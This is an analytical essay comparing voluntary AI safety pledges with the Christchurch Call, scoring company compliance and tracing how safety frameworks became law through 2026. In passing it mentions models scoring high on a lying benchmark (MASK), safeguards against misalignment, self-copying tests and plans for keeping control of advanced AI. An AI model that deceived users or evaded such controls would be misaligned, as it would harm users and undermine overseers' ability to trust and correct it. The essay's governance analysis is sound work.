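Most of the eight White House commitments are more specific than the Call's. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies commit to internal and external red-teaming, or having people attack a model to find its weaknesses and dangerous abilities. This testing is to cover whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons or hacking, and whether it can copy itself. The companies also promise to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The last two commitments are much vaguer. Companies will "prioritize research" on risks to society and build AI that helps with society's "greatest challenges", such as cancer, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

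The most useful of the eight promises is to publish a report on every significant new public release, covering the model's limitations and the safety tests. The promise sets no date, but outsiders can see when a company releases a model and look for the report then. The Christchurch Call promises "regular" reporting without tying it to any public event.

The scope clause limits some of this. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which then meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as strong as GPT-4 without having to report on it. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compares models with each company's own most advanced model. This was a sensible change, because a company well behind OpenAI might never have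 built anything that the July wording covered. But the later text also adds a qualification that companies need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

The companies intended their White House promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The Call has no such end point. The administration described the commitments as a "bridge to government action", a more modest claim than Ardern's that collaboration was the only option. But nobody would be checking compliance in the meantime, however long that lasted.

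The Bletchley Declaration contains almost nothing an outsider can check. Its signatories resolve to identify shared risks, develop "respective risk-based policies" and support a scientific network, and they look forward to meeting again in 2024. Around the time of the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to test models, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was to lead a report on the state of the science, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. Neither project was meant to check whether governments kept to the declaration.

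Seoul added a named document and a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its own rules for severe risks, by the next AI summit in France, which took place in February 2025. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out how a framework should work:

1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
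2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
4. It says what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk down far enough, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

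On the opening day of the French summit, anyone could check in a few minutes whether a company had a framework on its website, whereas the Advisory Network's evaluation of the Call took longer. But this check shows only whether the framework exists. The company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The companies accepted in a note that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not say who would assess this. A company that set its thresholds high enough could keep its word without ever holding back a model. It can also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

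The Paris Call has no deadline and no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. That is a step back from Seoul. But it goes further than any of the earlier pledges by committing signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. A company can therefore fail a standard it did not set itself. This commitment matters only in countries whose authorities have such standards.

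Developers' own promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support evaluation of their models by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. Testing a model is also different from checking whether its developer kept its promises, since an outside expert may find that a model is dangerous without learning whether the developer followed its own framework, kept the model's weights secure or reported a recent incident.

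None of the four AI pledges has a secretariat like the Christchurch Call's. The closest the Paris Call comes is a line about "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Such weak wording can still lead to results. The Christchurch Call's crisis protocol also began as only a possibility in the text, but the Call had officials whose job was to work on it.

### The place of civil society

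Civil society had little part in the first three AI pledges. The White House consulted 20 governments about the commitments. Vice President Kamala Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that month, but the administration listed the meeting as separate work on AI and did not say that they had influenced the text. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government gathered views from hundreds of UK stakeholders, and the summit's declaration includes civil society among those who "will need to work together".

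The companies and the British and South Korean governments produced the Seoul text, according to a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024*. In it, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public help to assess the companies' risks and their adherence to their frameworks. A company could satisfy this clause by writing that no outsiders help, but that admission would be public and critics could use it.

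The Paris Call gives civil society a more formal place than the Christchurch Call. Canada's list includes four groups: Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. Researchers also share in two of the three main commitments. But the four groups are specialist organisations, whereas the Christchurch Call's Advisory Network includes people from communities affected by attacks. The Dutch list omits all four groups. More importantly, signing gives them no right to see what the other signatories are doing or to publish a judgement on it. The Advisory Network turned out to lack the same rights.

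### Resemblance and influence

None of the four texts names the Christchurch Call. The omission is most telling in the Paris Call, which lists earlier efforts it builds on: the G7's Hiroshima process and its meeting in Evian, the Seoul commitments, a UN Security Council meeting and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

The Call could have influenced the later pledges in several ways. The White House consulted France and New Zealand, among other governments. Macron hosted both Paris meetings, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both texts. But Macron had already launched a Paris Call on cybersecurity in 2018, which governments, companies and civil society groups signed, so he did not need to get the idea from Christchurch. The dates also make Ardern's essay a less likely source for the White House commitments, because the administration had called in the heads of Google,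 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, the month before she published it. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late.

Influence is much easier to see among the AI pledges than between the Christchurch Call and those pledges. In Seoul, companies affirmed a list of "best practices" that matches the eight White House commitments in order and often in wording, and the Paris Call cites Seoul by name. The Paris Call resembles the Christchurch Call in form, but the texts provide no evidence that anyone copied the Christchurch Call.

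### How well does the analogy hold?

Whether or not anyone copied the Call, it may be a limited guide to how AI pledges work, because it asked companies for something fairly easy. Nearly every signatory already opposed terrorist videos, and no large platform depended on them for its income. The Seoul commitments call for companies, as a last resort, not to release a model. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, that means holding back its main product while competitors outside the pledge carry on. The Call came closest to the platforms' core business when it dealt with recommendation algorithms, and even there companies could refuse access to outside researchers.

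The harms differ as well. Those who met in Paris in 2019 were responding to an attack that had already happened, and they could later measure progress by how many minutes an attacker stayed on air. At Bletchley, governments wrote of a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI abilities that nobody fully understood. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will also disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one. If no catastrophe happens, it will be hard to tell whether a pledge helped. Vague terms are therefore a bigger problem in the AI pledges. The Call's signatories never defined terrorist content, but they all knew that the Christchurch video was an example. AI companies have no equally accepted example of an "intolerable" risk.

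These differences are smaller than they were in 2023. By November 2026 governments and companies were discussing how to share information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which a company can observe and report. Part of the danger from frontier AI also comes from misuse by outsiders, such as criminals who want help with a cyberattack, and these outsiders are a common opponent for companies and governments, as there was in 2019.

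A defender of the analogy could reply that the Christchurch Call's main lesson is about speed and borders. The Paris Call argues, much as Ardern did about the Christchurch video, that frontier models cross borders and that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. This is a good reply for emergencies. If attackers were using several companies' models against hospitals in several countries, officials would need to know whom to contact, and they could agree on a contact list without first settling how dangerous AI will become.

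Fast cooperation in an emergency does little to settle whether a model should be released in the first place. A company usually makes that decision alone, before any emergency, so what matters is whether anyone can persuade or compel it to wait. Fast cooperation may also come too late for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The Paris signatories promise to be able to shut down only what is "within their control", and a developer has no control over copies on other people's computers. In 2019 the platforms could at least delete the copies of the attack video that they found.

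## Have AI companies kept their pledges, and what made the difference?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises they could keep by publishing a document. They have been slower to let outsiders look for flaws, and by mid-2026 the leading developers had backed away from the most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model if they could not control its risks. The signatories of the White House and Seoul pledges appointed nobody to check compliance, so the evidence comes from academics and campaign groups that checked on their own initiative.

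### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

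Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better, since two extra months probably don't explain such a gap. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them.

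OpenAI, for example, earned 25 of the 30 points, including every point for red-teaming, sharing information, rewarding people who report flaws and marking AI-generated content. It lost one of the three points for protecting model weights because the researchers found no public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. It lost two of the seven points for public reporting, one on its model's limitations and one on the uses the model suits. It also lost one point for empowering its trust and safety team and another for helping citizens understand AI, a point that no company earned.

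Only the commitment on public reporting obliges companies to publish anything, so a zero on another commitment can mean that a company broke its promise or just that it published nothing about keeping it. OpenAI, for example, may well have a programme for catching employees who try to steal weights, and good reasons not to describe it. The method can also score a company too highly. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The researchers' search also went back to the start of 2023, half a year before anyone signed, so companies could score for things they were already doing.

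Companies scored highest on their promise to mark AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. Half of them made no models that generate audio or images and got the points automatically, but the other half averaged 83.9%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, apparently because they gave Palantir zero in one and full marks in the other.

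The 34.4% score for rewarding people who report flaws is more damaging than the score on model weights. A bounty works only if people know about it, so companies can't explain the low score by saying they kept their bounties secret. By contrast, every company reported what its models can do, which also advertises them.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul pledge was easier to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. By its count, six had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, four had fulfilled part of it, and six had failed and received an F. Meta, Mistral and xAI were among the ten that fell short. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and the group found vague risk thresholds at every company.

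The numbers had improved by December 2025, when twelve of the twenty companies that had by then signed had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

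Some of the frameworks lack the thresholds or the promise to stop that the Seoul text calls for. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. So ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had kept their pledge if any framework counts, and six had if the framework must contain all three elements.

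### When the rules got in the way

Companies then had to follow their frameworks while releasing new models every few months. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's monitoring, describes several cases where companies appear not to have followed their frameworks.

xAI is the clearest example of a company that did not fully keep its pledge. Its first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late. That version barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

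Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on the wording of its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Under the framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the text was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the text unambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

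Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. That same month, an update to its "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that it had done more tests before launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think users had already been using this new model. The suspicion may be wrong, but outsiders could not check it at the time. The White House promise of a report with each significant release was meant to prevent this situation.

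In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. This is a serious flaw in any such pledge, because the company looking for a danger is also the one that would have to stop if it found one. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their frameworks, but it does not seem to let them drop the promise to stop, which was part of the pledge itself.

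By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained the full Seoul promise six months earlier.

The latest outside grades come from the same index, for which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

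The institute behind these grades has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. The reviewers also judged safety by their own standards, so a C does not mean that a company broke its pledges. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in their own controls. That is a reasonable complaint about the grade, but it does not explain why Mistral still had no full safety framework to show the reviewers two years after promising one in Seoul. Mistral signed the Paris Call five months later.

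### Why some promises held better than others

Specific wording helps less than one might expect. "Establish an insider threat detection programme" is among the most specific of the White House commitments, yet at most two of the sixteen companies showed that they had done it. xAI's 50% limit was even more specific, and xAI still breached it. Precise wording does make a breach visible, as it did for xAI, whereas OpenAI could argue about what its own text meant.

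The Seoul deadline probably did more to get companies to publish frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, discussed three frameworks, and by December 2025 there were twelve. Several companies published theirs within days of the deadline. But a company can meet a deadline without doing much of the work, as xAI did with its placeholders.

The record best fits the explanation that companies kept pledges when doing so did little harm to their business. Companies readily described their models' abilities, which helps sell the models. Publishing a framework takes some staff time and carries a little legal risk. Pausing a leading model could make a company lose its place in the market, and four of the leading developers weakened their promises to pause.

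Competition makes it hard for a company to pause. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change of policy by saying the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that hurt returns, so companies would discard their frameworks "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Those conditions are sensible for a company worried about its rivals, but they also mean that no company has to pause first.

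Public scoring has had a modest effect at best. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said five of the nine companies had answered it, whereas hardly any were interested at first. But Tegmark is judging his own project, and answering a survey takes little effort. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, and three of them received failing grades. Scoring seems to work on companies that already care about their reputation for safety. It has had little effect on Mistral, which the Midas Project had publicly marked down in February 2025.

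The prospect of laws requiring a written framework has had a clearer effect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The timing does not prove that the law caused these changes, since the companies also had more capable models to worry about. But a general rise in caution is an unlikely explanation, because largely the same companies were weakening their promises to pause, which no law required them to keep.

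### What nuclear power and aviation had

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry consortia were key to making operations safer in nuclear power and aviation. It concludes that similar voluntary schemes can play an important part in governing frontier AI, because they draw on the companies' own expertise and resources.

The conditions in those industries were unusually good, though. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and rate every plant. The heads of the other operators learn the ratings, as does the industry's insurer, which considers them when setting premiums. The institute keeps its reports from the public, much as the Christchurch Call's Advisory Network ended up doing with its evaluations of signatories.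 Secrecy did less harm in the nuclear case because the people who saw the ratings could penalize an operator for a bad one, and they were backed by a federal regulator with the power to close a plant.

Nuclear operators also had good reason to want each other's plants to be safe, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They rarely lost customers to a rival when they shut a reactor for repairs, whereas an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers within weeks.

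Aviation is closer to AI in this respect, because airlines do compete for passengers. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers and the American regulator formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and agree on fixes. Over the next ten years, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by about four-fifths, though better aircraft and equipment also contributed. The team could learn from a long record of crashes, whereas AI companies have far fewer accidents to study. Their pledges also gave no regulator a role comparable to the American regulator's role in the team.

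*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. That body answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unless a government agency oversaw the AI body in the same way, the companies would still be supervising themselves, though as a group rather than individually.

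### How the safety framework became a legal duty

The promise to publish a safety framework has come closer to becoming law than any other AI pledge. It began as a proposal by METR and a policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023. In Seoul, companies jointly promised to publish frameworks by a deadline. By the start of 2026, a California law, SB 53, required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them.

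The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties bind them either way, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't meet them. The code is also stricter than the Seoul text. Signatories must define their risk tiers measurably, so that it is possible to tell when a model has reached one, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do.

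California made the promise enforceable but let companies decide most of its content. The law does not set the thresholds or require a developer to hold back a model that crosses one. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because every firm commitment in a framework they must follow is a legal risk.

Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic could change them, and within weeks it had dropped the most important one. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

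One argument for leaving the content open comes from the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules but wouldn't leave them to the companies either. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the board.

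### Do pledges prepare the ground for law or delay it?

When the companies signed in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio said the pledge was an important step towards international governance but would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The opposing worry is that a pledge reduces the pressure to act. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. A government that collects such commitments can benefit from the same illusion.

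California and New York are the best evidence for Bengio's view. Their legislators made an existing practice compulsory, and companies that already had frameworks could hardly call the requirement impossible. Gallagher thinks nothing would have passed without building on the industry's approach. If she is right, the pledges made these laws possible but also kept them weak.

The EU's experience supports neither side very well. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, so the pledges did not bring it about, and they did not stop it either. The pledges gave the drafters of the code less than two years of companies' experience in writing frameworks to draw on.

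Federal regulation in the United States looks more like a case of delay. The 2023 commitments were supposed to be replaced by regulation. President Biden's executive order on AI came closest to that, but the Trump administration rescinded it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. OpenAI backs FRONTIER, one of several federal bills on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. It is doubtful that the pledges caused any of this, because Congress might have done nothing without them. The pledges also did not stop the government from acting when it wanted to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

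In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Trump administration pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. They promised internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the pledge as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. It is the strongest evidence for the view that pledges delay law, because the government is using the pledge as its policy.

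The pledge goes further than its predecessors in one way, because the companies have agreed to pay outsiders to check on them. The original text had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will also write the minimum standards for their own safety controls, which they have until 31 January 2027 to put in place, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.
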